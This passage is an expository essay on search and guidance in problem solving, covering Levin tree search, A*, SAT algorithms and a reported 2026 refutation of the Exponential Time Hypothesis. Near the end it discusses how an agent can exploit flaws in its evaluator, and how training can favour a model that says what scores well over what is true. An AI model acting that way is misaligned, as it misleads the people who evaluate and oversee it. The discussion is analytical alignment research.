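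Combining both signals worked well in three of four test games. In a crafting game, the combination needed an average of 1,348 expansions per problem, compared with 306,000 for ordinary Levin tree search. On a route-planning puzzle, it needed 56 compared with 217. In a diamond-collecting game, it solved all 100 test problems with an average of 93 expansions, while ordinary Levin tree search solved only ten. Some of these gaps reflect training more than search, because methods that ran out of training time were tested with policies that had learned very little. On Sokoban, the combination needed 1,736 expansions, slightly fewer than the 1,914 for ordinary Levin tree search, but a standard heuristic search needed only 1,201. The researchers suspect that Sokoban positions don't divide as clearly into regions.

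### Language models as policies

A language model can also serve as a policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) used a model's probabilities to guide Levin tree search through chains of reasoning. Each step is a "thought", such as one move in a block-stacking puzzle or one inference in a logic problem. The model generates up to three thoughts at a time, and the search selects which chain to continue.

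They compared Levin tree search mainly with depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. If the model gives two opening thoughts probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, depth-first search may explore everything that follows from the first before trying the second, whereas Levin tree search soon returns to the second.

With an eight-billion-parameter model, Levin tree search solved 70.4 per cent of the logic problems and depth-first search solved 49.0 per cent. On block puzzles that need four moves, the scores were 28.6 and 19.0 per cent. With a one-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied on the block puzzles at 2.4 per cent. A better search order evidently helps only if the probabilities are informative. All the models were small and from 2024, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

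The d/π limit also guarantees less here than in Sokoban. It covers only the chains that the model proposed, so the search misses any good thought that the model didn't sample. And it limits only the time to reach a complete answer, which may be wrong. A Sokoban program can check whether it has solved a level, but this search has no test for correctness, so it stops at the first complete answer.

### A* and the shortest solution

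Levin tree search does not guarantee short solutions. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues trained a policy to guide it on Rubik's Cube, which has 12 possible moves at each step. The search solved scrambled cubes in 498 expansions on average, or about six per move, but its solutions averaged 82 moves. DeepCubeA, an earlier system designed to find near-shortest solutions, averaged 21.5 moves and needed about 600,000 expansions.

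DeepCubeA used a variant of A* (pronounced "A star"), the classic method for finding shortest solutions. For each node, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to a heuristic estimate of the number remaining, then expands the node with the lowest total. For a driver, the estimate could be the straight-line distance to the destination, which ignores the layout of the roads. If the estimate is never too high, the first solution A* returns is a shortest one, because any shorter solution would pass through an unexpanded node with a lower total, which A* would have expanded first.

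With a perfect estimate, A* can go straight to the goal. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that if the estimate is never wrong by more than a fixed number of steps, the number of expansions still grows only in proportion to the length of the solution.

Helmert and Röger (2007) show in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that this fails for many standard test problems in automated planning. In one of them, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. Task 7 of the standard set has 16 balls, a shortest plan of 47 steps, and 10,092,544 possible states of the robot and the balls. If the estimate is always 1 too low, except at the goal, A* has to examine 5,046,269 of these states. If it is always 3 too low (but never below 0), A* has to examine all but 34 of them.

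This happens because the robot can move the balls in any order, so about half of all states lie on some 47-step plan. At each of these states before the goal, the steps taken and the true number remaining add up to 47, but the estimate is one too low, so A* calculates a total of 46. At the goal the estimate is correct and the total is 47, so A* must examine every state with a total of 46 before it can rule out a 46-step plan. When the estimate is three too low, states on plans that waste two steps also get a total of 46, and these plans pass through nearly all the remaining states. In this task, the nearly perfect estimate therefore cuts the number of states examined by about half, which is one bit of guidance, and the slightly worse estimate saves almost nothing.

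In a similar example from Helmert and Röger, the top block of a tower has to go to the bottom. With an estimate that is 1 too low, A* examines at least five states for a tower of three blocks and at least 2,605,384 for a tower of 14. Estimates are rarely this good in practice. For the test problems whose shortest plans are hard to compute, a fast heuristic with a fixed maximum error can exist only if P = NP.

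### Why Pohl's result doesn't apply

Pohl assumed that there is a single goal state, the number of choices per step stays the same as problems get larger, and only one route leads to each state. Under these conditions there is only one shortest path, and A* can't stray far from it. A wrong turn adds two steps, one out and one back, so an estimate that is 3 steps too low can lead A* at most one step off the path. If a 50-step path has three wrong turns at each step, A* examines about 200 states.

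In Gripper, by contrast, many routes lead to the same state. For example, the robot can move balls 1 to 4 to the new room in any order and end in the same state. The number of states on shortest plans therefore grows exponentially with the number of balls, and A* has no basis for choosing among these plans. Helmert and Röger note that all the common planning benchmarks break the assumption of a single route to each state.

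### Any plan or the shortest plan

These results concern planners that guarantee a shortest plan. Helmert and Röger discuss two such planners, and neither could solve more than eight of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable time and memory. FF, a planner that accepts any valid plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Most of the work in optimal planning goes into proving that no shorter plan exists, and planners that accept any valid plan can skip that proof.

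With the nearly perfect estimate, a planner that needs only a working plan would finish task 7 in about 47 steps by always moving to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. It would examine very few states, whereas a planner that must find the shortest plan would have to examine five million with the same estimate.

Landmarks lose much of their value when a search must guarantee the shortest solution, because a shorter one might lie away from them. Orseau and colleagues prove this in their 2024 paper for a tree with two choices per step. With ten landmarks five steps apart, their rerooted search takes on the order of 10 × 2⁵ = 320 expansions to find a solution. In some trees of this kind, any method that guarantees the shortest solution needs on the order of 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, expansions. Accepting a solution up to twice the shortest length lowers this to around 2²⁵, or 34 million.

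When a planner does need the shortest plan, Helmert and Röger recommend looking for improvements other than a more accurate estimate. In Gripper, it matters how many balls the robot has moved, but not which ones. A planner can therefore treat all states with the same number of balls in each place as one state. If it also ignores which arm holds which ball, the ten million states of task 7 shrink to 96, which even a blind search can easily handle.

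## Do the hardest problems require exhaustive search?

Guidance saves time only if a solver can work it out faster than it could try the candidates. Scheduling, circuit design and many other fields have problems for which nobody knows how to do this reliably. Many computer scientists came to believe that the time needed to solve them must grow exponentially, as it does with exhaustive search. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the best-known precise version of this belief.

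### Satisfiability and P versus NP

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which is the task in Trevisan's proof. The goal is to find values for n true-or-false variables that make a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z", that must all be true. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three parts. Checking one assignment of values takes a single pass through the list, but there are 2ⁿ assignments. For 100 variables, a computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

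In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P therefore equals NP if and only if SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Whether it does was still an open question in November 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he expected solving it to require techniques AI would not find on its own.

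### Reading the formula

Even a simple use of the formula can shorten a SAT solver's search. The clause "x or y or not z" rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables. A solver can pick such a clause, try the other seven settings, and continue with another clause under each. Each choice sets three variables, so a formula with n variables leaves at most 7^(n/3), or about 1.913ⁿ, combinations to try.

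The PPSZ algorithm, named after its four inventors, does far better. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses forces a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. If the finished assignment fails, it starts again. On a 100-variable formula with exactly one solution, the clauses force about 61 variables on average, and the other 39 coin tosses must all come out right. That takes around 420 billion attempts, compared with 10³⁰ possible assignments. The open-problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* lists about 1.307ⁿ steps as the best bound for 3-SAT before October 2026, from Scheder's analysis of PPSZ and a later refinement by Jiang and Cai.

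PPSZ fits the residual reading closely because it infers variables' values where it can and guesses blindly where it can't. It leaves about 0.39 bits per variable to trial and error.

### Two hypotheses about brute force

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. As Fortnow states it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), there is some constant c > 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Under ETH, better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

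The strong version, SETH, concerns longer clauses. A clause with 20 parts rules out only about one in a million settings of its variables, so it does little to narrow the search. SETH held that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k at which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Even an algorithm that took 2^(0.99n) steps for every clause length would have refuted it.

The main evidence for both hypotheses was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gave his old reasons for believing ETH in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He had already wished for stronger evidence, like Cook and Levin's theorem, which ties SAT to every other problem in NP. He had similar reasons for thinking that nobody could improve much on n² steps for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up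 to zero. Anthropic then found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, so years of failed attempts were evidently weak grounds for thinking that no better method existed.

### The refutation of October 2026

OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on 26 October. For formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed limit on clause length, the algorithm takes

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

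steps, where O hides constant factors. The first part is polynomial, so the exponent of the second part matters most. Divided by n, it is proportional to log log n / √(log n), which falls towards zero as n grows and so eventually drops below any c. It falls very slowly. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. Because the bound holds for every fixed clause length, it refutes SETH too.

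Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in about 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the intended result, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

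### Counting solutions without trying assignments

Both algorithms count a formula's solutions. To see how this can be faster than trying every assignment, suppose a formula's clauses fall into two groups, each with 20 variables of its own and one variable that they share. Trying every assignment means checking 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion. But once the shared variable has a value, the groups no longer affect each other. For each of its two values, a solver can count the solutions of each group separately and multiply the counts, then add the two results. This takes about four million checks.

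Most formulas do not divide so neatly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's method handles them. The method turns the formula into a network of K nodes with an edge between every pair. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. In a simple network, a node could stand for a group of clauses, and its table could hold a 1 for settings that satisfy them and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the nodes' entries for each choice of strings, then adding up the products, gives the number of solutions.

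Computing this sum directly would still take exponential time. The algorithm instead rewrites the conditions that link the nodes as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which can be computed quickly if the nodes are combined in the right order. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network.

Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and divides the exponent per bit by √2. If it starts with two nodes, then after j levels K = 2^(2ʲ), so log₂ K = 2ʲ. The exponent per bit has then been divided by (√2)ʲ, which equals √(log₂ K), and this produces the square root in the running time. For example, four levels handle 65,536 nodes and cut the exponent per bit to a quarter.

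A solver that can count solutions can also find one. It first checks that the count is not zero. Then it sets the first variable to true and counts again. If no solutions remain, it switches the variable to false. It repeats this for each remaining variable. A formula with 100 variables needs at most 101 counts, and the first complete assignment the solver produces is correct. This is the maximum possible guidance per trial, although the counts may take extremely long.

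### Why the algorithms are useless in practice

On formulas of any realistic size, the new methods save no work over exhaustive search. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is itself an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version in the appendix is an exhaustive search below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

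Majdoddin made a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, its proven bound originally beat the best earlier methods for counting solutions only above about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin lowered this threshold to about 2^420 clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold is still 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. He also proved, using a simplified model of the computation required, that no algorithm in a class that includes every known construction of this type can help below about 2^6,000 variables.

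Fortnow expects that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind most practical SAT solvers. These solvers set variables one at a time until they reach a contradiction, work out which choices caused it, and add a clause that forbids that combination. If setting x and y both to true always leads to a contradiction, the new clause removes a quarter of all assignments. Such solvers still take exponential time in the worst case, but they often solve large industrial formulas because one failed trial can rule out many assignments.

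### Which hardness results survive

Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed ETH or SETH. One of these problems is finding k people in a group of n who all know one another. Trying every set of k people takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that this was essentially the best possible. That conclusion is no longer supported, though Fortnow points out that it may still be true.

The refutation also applies to guessing more generally. A nondeterministic Turing machine is an imaginary computer that may guess at any step and succeeds if some sequence of guesses works. An ordinary computer can imitate it by trying all the sequences, which takes exponential time. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can imitate t steps of such a machine in 2^O(t log log t / √(log t)) steps. Exhaustive search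 over guesses is therefore never necessary for large enough t. However, t includes the time spent checking the guesses, so the saving disappears if the check takes much longer than the guessing.

Translating a problem into SAT can cancel the saving in the same way. Some network problems require all the chosen points to be connected, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the natural SAT encoding of this requirement uses about n log n variables. The extra factor of log n is larger than what the new algorithms save.

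The refutation adds nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, where the task is to find which of n numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, but that is already far fewer than the 2^n an exhaustive search needs. A solver can split the numbers into two halves, list every sum each half can make, and look for one sum from each list that together reach the target. With 60 numbers, this means listing about a billion sums per half instead of checking a billion billion subsets.

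Much of the theory survives if the exponents change slightly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it. The new algorithms don't, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^0.99. If the hypothesis is true, the time needed for 3-SAT still grows almost exponentially with the number of variables n, but the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero.

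### A failed proof that SAT needs exhaustive search

A year before the refutation, *Frontiers of Computer Science* published "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search", which claimed to prove that SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for every δ below 1. Such a proof would also have shown that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

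The paper also claimed a minimum running time for puzzles in which each of n variables can take d values, giving dⁿ possible assignments. Williams already had a faster algorithm for puzzles in which each constraint links two variables. It splits the variables into three equal groups and represents each assignment to a group as a point, so each group has d^(n/3) points. A line joins two points from different groups if they are compatible, so any solution forms a triangle. Fast matrix multiplication can find a triangle among N points in about N^2.37 steps, so the whole search takes about d^(0.79n) steps. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since lowered the exponent 2.37 to 2.25. This reduces the search to about d^(0.75n) steps.

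One objection in the paper's defense was that Williams's algorithm needs exponential memory. Allender answered, in an update on Computational Complexity (2025), that the memory is no greater than the running time, which is below the claimed minimum.

The conclusion about SAT could still be true. The refutation of ETH covers only formulas with a fixed limit on clause length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for clauses of any length is still open. But a proof would have to cover every possible algorithm, including methods like Williams's that don't go through complete assignments.

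### What a proof of P ≠ NP would show

A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that no algorithm solves every SAT formula in polynomial time. This is much weaker than saying SAT requires exhaustive search. For example, P ≠ NP would still allow an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, that is about 10³⁰ steps, while an exhaustive search would have about 10³⁰¹ assignments to check.

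In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Its central problem is to compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. This means choosing one entry from every row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all the possible choices. The proof implies that no method using only addition and multiplication can do this in polynomially many steps, but computing the permanent still doesn't require going through every choice. A formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 replaces the n! products with about 2ⁿ terms. For a 20 × 20 table, that is about a million terms instead of 2.4 billion billion products.

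Most researchers accept P ≠ NP and the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve SAT in polynomial time. The stronger assumption would limit how much guidance a fast generator can provide. If a fast generator solved every solvable formula of n variables with a chance of at least 1/n³ per trial, repeating it about n³ times would solve SAT in polynomial time. Under this assumption, every fast generator therefore leaves more than 3 log₂ n bits to trial on some formulas, and the same argument works for any other multiple of log₂ n. This supports a version of the residual reading, but only for fast generators and the hardest formulas. With 1,000 variables, 3 log₂ n is about 30 bits out of a possible 1,000.

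### Searching a black box

Exhaustive search is unavoidable when one of N candidates is right and the solver can only submit them to a black box. The solver then needs (N + 1)/2 trials on average, as with the silent lock.

A quantum computer can do better, because it can submit a combination of all the candidates at once. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of seeing that candidate when the computer reads out its answer. In the method Lov Grover published in 1996, each probe reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude. The computer then replaces every amplitude a with 2 × (the average amplitude) − a.

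With four candidates, all the amplitudes start at ½. The probe changes the right one to −½, which makes the average ¼. The second step changes the right amplitude to 1 and the others to 0, so a single probe finds the answer with certainty. For large N, Grover's method needs about 0.79 × √N probes, or 79 for the lock with 10,000 codes. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can improve fundamentally on √N probes.

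These limits apply only if the solver must treat the problem as a black box. A quantum computer that treated a SAT formula with n variables this way would need about 2^(n/2), or 1.414ⁿ, probes. The PPSZ algorithm, which reads the formula, takes about 1.307ⁿ steps on an ordinary computer. For 100 variables, that is around 2,000 times fewer.

### Proofs of unknown length

A SAT solver can stop once it has tried every assignment, but an exhaustive search for a mathematical proof has no such endpoint, because a proof can be any length. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof.

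No computable rule can determine when to stop looking for a proof. Suppose a rule could use the length of a statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then list every string of symbols up to that limit and check whether any of them was a proof. If none was, the statement would have no proof. This procedure would decide whether any given statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

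Proof search therefore has to be open-ended, but it doesn't have to be blind. A solver that doesn't know how long to continue can still have good reasons to try one approach first, such as the success of a similar proof. Like Schmidhuber's system, it can also guard against bad guidance by splitting its time equally. If it spends half its time on promising ideas and half working through a list of all possible proofs, it will eventually find a proof if there is one.

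A solver cannot have a guaranteed minimum of guidance for every theorem. If a generator always finished each attempt, and a computable rule gave a minimum chance, above zero, that it would prove any provable statement of a given length, a computer could use it to decide whether any statement is provable. The computer would run through the possible outcomes of the generator's coin tosses until the remaining outcomes had a combined probability below that minimum. If it had found no proof by then, the statement would have none. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, so no such rule can exist. A generator can still be very good at proving the theorems mathematicians care about.

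## Can design or reasoning replace trying candidates?

People often deal with unfamiliar practical problems without going through long lists of possible solutions. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the example of Benito, whose jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these jobs only once, but did them reasonably well.

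Wentworth thinks people can solve problems by working on constraints and subproblems, in contrast to "babble and prune", a name used on the forum LessWrong for producing candidate solutions and discarding the unpromising ones. If he is right, a general problem solver can do most of its work before it has a complete candidate to test.

### A trip to the grocery store

Wentworth describes how someone might plan a shopping trip. Free time is scarce, so the planner looks at the calendar first. The choice of store can wait, because there are a dozen in different places. Frozen food has to get home quickly, so a time towards the end of the day is better. The planner then picks a store near wherever they will be beforehand, and leaves details such as the exact route for later.

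Suppose the week has 40 possible time slots and only one is suitable. Two of the 12 stores are close enough to use in that slot, so two of the 480 combinations of slot and store work. Trying combinations at random takes about 160 checks on average. Finding the slot first and then a nearby store takes about 25. But taking one store at a time and checking it against every slot takes about 154, almost as many as trying combinations at random.

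The order matters so much because the planner can tell whether a slot is free without knowing the store, but needs to know the slot to judge whether a store is convenient. As with the clicking lock, splitting the problem helps only because the planner can judge one part on its own.

### Getting a heuristic by dropping rules

The shopper began by ignoring everything except time. Computer scientists call this relaxing a problem. The solver drops some constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a heuristic for the full problem. In Wentworth's other example, ignoring the walls of a maze leaves a straight line to the exit, so a solver can first explore the corridors that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit.

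A program can produce such heuristics by deleting conditions from a problem's rules. For example, in the sliding-tile puzzle, numbered tiles fill all but one square of a grid, and a tile can move to a square if the square is adjacent and empty. If the program deletes the condition that the square must be empty, tiles can slide over one another, and the shortest solution moves each tile directly to its place. If only three tiles are out of place, by 1, 2 and 3 squares, this takes six moves. If the program deletes both conditions, each tile can jump to its place in one move, so the same three tiles need only three moves.

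Neither estimate is ever too high, because any solution that obeys the full rules also obeys the looser ones. A* needs this property to guarantee a shortest solution. The program gets useful guidance from the rules alone, before anyone has tried a move.

Leon Lang, a commenter on Wentworth's post, objected that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because the solver must already have a suitable way of dividing the problem into constraints. Relaxation is also useless if the solver drops every constraint, which gives an estimate that is zero moves or almost uninformative, or drops none, which leaves the original problem. A solver may have to try several versions, but there are not many, since two constraints allow four versions and ten allow 1,024.

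Wentworth also argues that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time can start with the calendar whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. This weakens Campbell's premise that a solver going beyond what it knows can only generate candidates and select among them by testing, because a solver with a new goal often already knows a good deal about its environment.

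### What the planner still has to try

Lang also asked how the planner solves each constraint, and whether that "usually involve[s] babbling". A website may show only the stores that are open, but the computer behind it might still have to go through all the stores. Chess players sometimes consider one move after another, and Lang recalled the champion Magnus Carlsen saying in an interview that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions.

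Wentworth replied that babbling is fine once the solver has reduced the problem to a few separate choices. If a tenth of the options for each choice are acceptable, independent guesses succeed on average once in 100 attempts when there are two choices, but once in ten billion when there are ten. Most of the work therefore goes into breaking the large problem into small ones.

Under this reply, the residual reading still holds, but the remaining search is small. A computer that checks 12 stores in alphabetical order is searching blindly, but with so few stores it doesn't need a cleverer method. Even with a million stores, a computer with a list sorted by closing time can find the first that closes after nine in about 20 comparisons, because each comparison halves the list. Someone has to sort the list first, but many shoppers can then use it.

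The approach works less well when a problem can't be split into parts that can be solved separately. In 3-SAT, satisfying any one clause is trivial, but satisfying all of them together is hard. Solving the problem with most of the clauses dropped may reveal very little about the full solution. Wentworth doesn't claim that his kind of planner can solve every problem with a short description, and notes that this would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. He expects the planner to handle a broad range of problems in a realistic environment.

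He gives two reasons why realistic problems might divide into smaller ones. The same few scarce resources, such as time and money, limit many different plans, and distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities. This is plausible for errands and much of engineering, but it is an empirical claim, and he supports it with examples instead of measurements.

### From enumeration to calculation

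Wentworth's opponents partly disagree with him about what counts as search. Ivan Vendrov described a program as search-like if it works by "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". On this view, A* and gradient descent are typical searches, because they often evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. People are much less search-like, since they might directly evaluate a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Methods such as Gaussian elimination are the least search-like, because they calculate the answer without evaluating any alternatives.

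Two equations are enough to show the difference:

2x + y = 11

x + 3y = 18

Doubling the second equation gives 2x + 6y = 36. Subtracting the first leaves 5y = 25, so y is 5 and x is 3. The table compares this calculation with two other ways of finding the same answer, for a solver that knows x and y are whole numbers between 0 and 99.

| Method | What the solver uses | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A way to check any pair of numbers | Up to 10,000 |
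| Gradient descent | How the error changes with x and y | 22 steps to get within 0.01 |
| Elimination | The fact that both equations are linear | 1 |

The figure for gradient descent assumes that it starts with both numbers at 0, reduces the sum of the squared errors, and uses the best fixed step size. The solver needs fewer candidates as it uses more of the problem's structure, but the methods that need fewer candidates apply to fewer problems. If the equations contained an unfamiliar function of x, elimination might no longer work, but enumeration still could.

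A general solver therefore also has to choose a method. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter, described this choice for least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. The solver recognises the type of problem, remembers that inverting a matrix (a relative of elimination) will solve it, judges that this will work, and does the calculation. An experienced solver needs to consider only one method, but could have rejected it, for example because the problem had too many dimensions for the calculation to be practical. The solver still proposes and tests a method, even though the first proposal passes.

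Wentworth uses "search" for any process that accepts a broad range of problems and returns plans that solve them, however it finds those plans. Vendrov would call this optimisation and reserve "search" for some of its forms. Under Wentworth's definition, the claim that general problem solving requires search is almost trivial. It does not imply that general problem solving requires blind trial, or even comparing two candidates.

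### Choosing the best of all possible plans

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a planner can do better by considering only a few plans than by scoring every possible plan and picking the winner. Any practical method of scoring plans makes mistakes, and the more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of a mistake, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

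Suppose one plan in a million is bad but gets the top score on the test. A planner that considers three random plans has about a three in a million chance of finding such a plan. One that considers ten million will almost certainly find one. If no sound plan scores as high, a planner that considers every possible plan is certain to choose a bad one.

Turner illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard. In the other, he cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans. The two boys behave alike at first. But as the second boy gets cleverer, he finds more errors in her judgement, until he discovers some meaningless scribbles that would make her rate a plan "10 million" instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first boy has no reason to look for such errors.

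Replacing trial with calculation would not remove this danger. Twenty bits of guidance towards high scores select for them about as strongly as a million blind trials. A planner that could calculate the top-scoring plan directly would therefore produce the same scribbles on its first attempt. Turner's argument is about how strongly a planner selects for a flawed score, whether or not its search is blind.

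Turner's own sketch of a better agent still generates and tests. The agent starts with an empty plan and draws five possible changes from a learned model. It accepts a change if it expects the result to produce more of what it values, and continues until it finds no improvement. The learned model guides the search, and the agent considers few candidates. He thinks such an agent would also avoid very wide searches, because it could predict that they would turn up plans that fool it. One critic replied that planners generally have to live with the optimiser's curse. Turner answered that a small error is very different from the largest possible one. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on the agent knowing enough about its own weaknesses to avoid them.

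### Inaccessible information

The same difficulty arises when developers train an AI system, because training favours whatever scores well. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts what Alice will say. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. The model might develop a detailed representation of her thoughts, but developers can't check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. Christiano calls information of this kind inaccessible. His other examples include whether an argument is correct, as opposed to convincing, and whether a computer has been hacked, as opposed to what appears on its screen.

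Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, explains the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Developers train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements well. They also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. Since they don't know the true laws, they can only reward explanations that are short and seem plausible. This trains the model to produce plausible explanations, which may be quite different from true ones.

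Christiano describes an "instrumental policy" that works out which answer will score best and gives that answer. On questions that people can check perfectly, it may score exactly as well as an honest policy, in which case the score can't help select the honest one. On other questions, the instrumental policy may score higher, because it always says what people find most plausible. A better generator wouldn't help, because the test can't identify the honest policy.

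One commenter doubted that the model in Flint's story would contain Newton's laws, since people could predict the positions of stars long before Newton. That would make the developers' position worse, because they could not tell from accurate predictions which theory the model was using, or whether it had anything a person would call a theory.

### Design and search in engineering

Flint concludes that developers need to understand how a model works inside and should consider ways of building AI other than searching for whatever scores well. He notes that it would be odd to make chopsticks the way developers train models, with one department making sticks of all shapes and another returning only a score for each. Engineers designed aeroplanes, microwaves and ballpoint pens from an understanding of the parts, perhaps with some search for particular components.

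Flint calls the machine learning approach "blind search", but he objects to poor control, not to a lack of guidance. He acknowledges that developers use it because recognising a good solution is often easier than designing one, and because in 2020 nobody knew how to design a program from first principles that could tell cats from dogs.

Counting trials understates the advantage of design, because reasoning can replace most of the testing of a candidate as well as most of the search for one. Consider a program that sorts ten numbers, each from 0 to 99. There are 10²⁰ possible lists, so a billion tests would cover only one in a hundred billion of them. But suppose the program takes one number at a time and inserts it in the right place among those already sorted. Each insertion keeps the sorted numbers in order, so the method works for lists of any length.

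In a comment on Flint's reply, Christiano agreed that design's success in other fields was a reason for hope, but said that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought "design" was basically another word for finding some way to do it, and noted that AI had no history of competitive designs to build on. Another commenter summarised the history of AI as a long attempt to engineer sophisticated systems without search, which went poorly until people used search on a very large scale. Flint agreed that this was a fair one-sentence summary, but said it had many exceptions, such as self-driving cars, which at the time used search mainly for perception and parts of planning.

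This record is strong evidence about which approach has worked, but weaker evidence that design can't work. Failed attempts to beat the best algorithms for 3SUM also seemed like persuasive evidence that they couldn't be beaten, until an AI system succeeded. Christiano was most hopeful about design by AI systems, which, like search, could use large amounts of computing power. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which shows that an AI system can design an algorithm. Training, which is a search, had produced the model, but the algorithm came with a proof that it works.

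The history of engineering is also less one-sided than Flint's examples suggest. People used search long before large-scale automation. Farmers bred better crops and animals for thousands of years with little idea of how heredity worked, and doctors had a smallpox vaccine before anyone had a clear concept of a virus.

### Is there search inside design?

The commenter Vaniver argued that most designs contain search, and that any design that isn't "a fully formed vision from God" is a hybrid. For example, an engineer may design a neural network using a standard component that the machine learning community found partly by trying many others. Vaniver's main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its developers gave it the rules of each game and a hand-written procedure for looking ahead, and it learned to judge moves and positions through training. A later program, MuZero, also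 learned its own model of the game. Vaniver thought that extending search in this way brought only a modest improvement, whereas Go programs that use search far outperform those that don't.

In Vaniver's view, design differs from search because it comes with an account of why the product will work. A search shows only that something worked when someone tested it. On this view, a designer can try many candidates, and the product still counts as designed if the finished account is sound.

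Flint later observed himself writing a small program to set up projects on Google's cloud service. He worked for about five hours over three days and stopped every ten minutes to note what he was doing and why. Most of the work felt more like following familiar recipes than searching. But at one point the server returned an error that normally means the user lacks permission. Flint spent some time changing how the program logged in, which didn't help. He then tried the names of both real and made-up projects, and found that the server gave the same error for any project that didn't exist.

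Flint's first idea was wrong but far from blind, because that error usually indicates a permission problem. His later tests were informative because he chose them to distinguish between two explanations. Christiano responded that people may search through possibilities in their mental models without being aware of it. Flint's notes can't rule this out, and he acknowledged that the task involved little algorithmic difficulty. But the notes do suggest that a competent person with good components and recipes can design something useful in only a handful of visible trials.

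### Can a designed system have new ideas?

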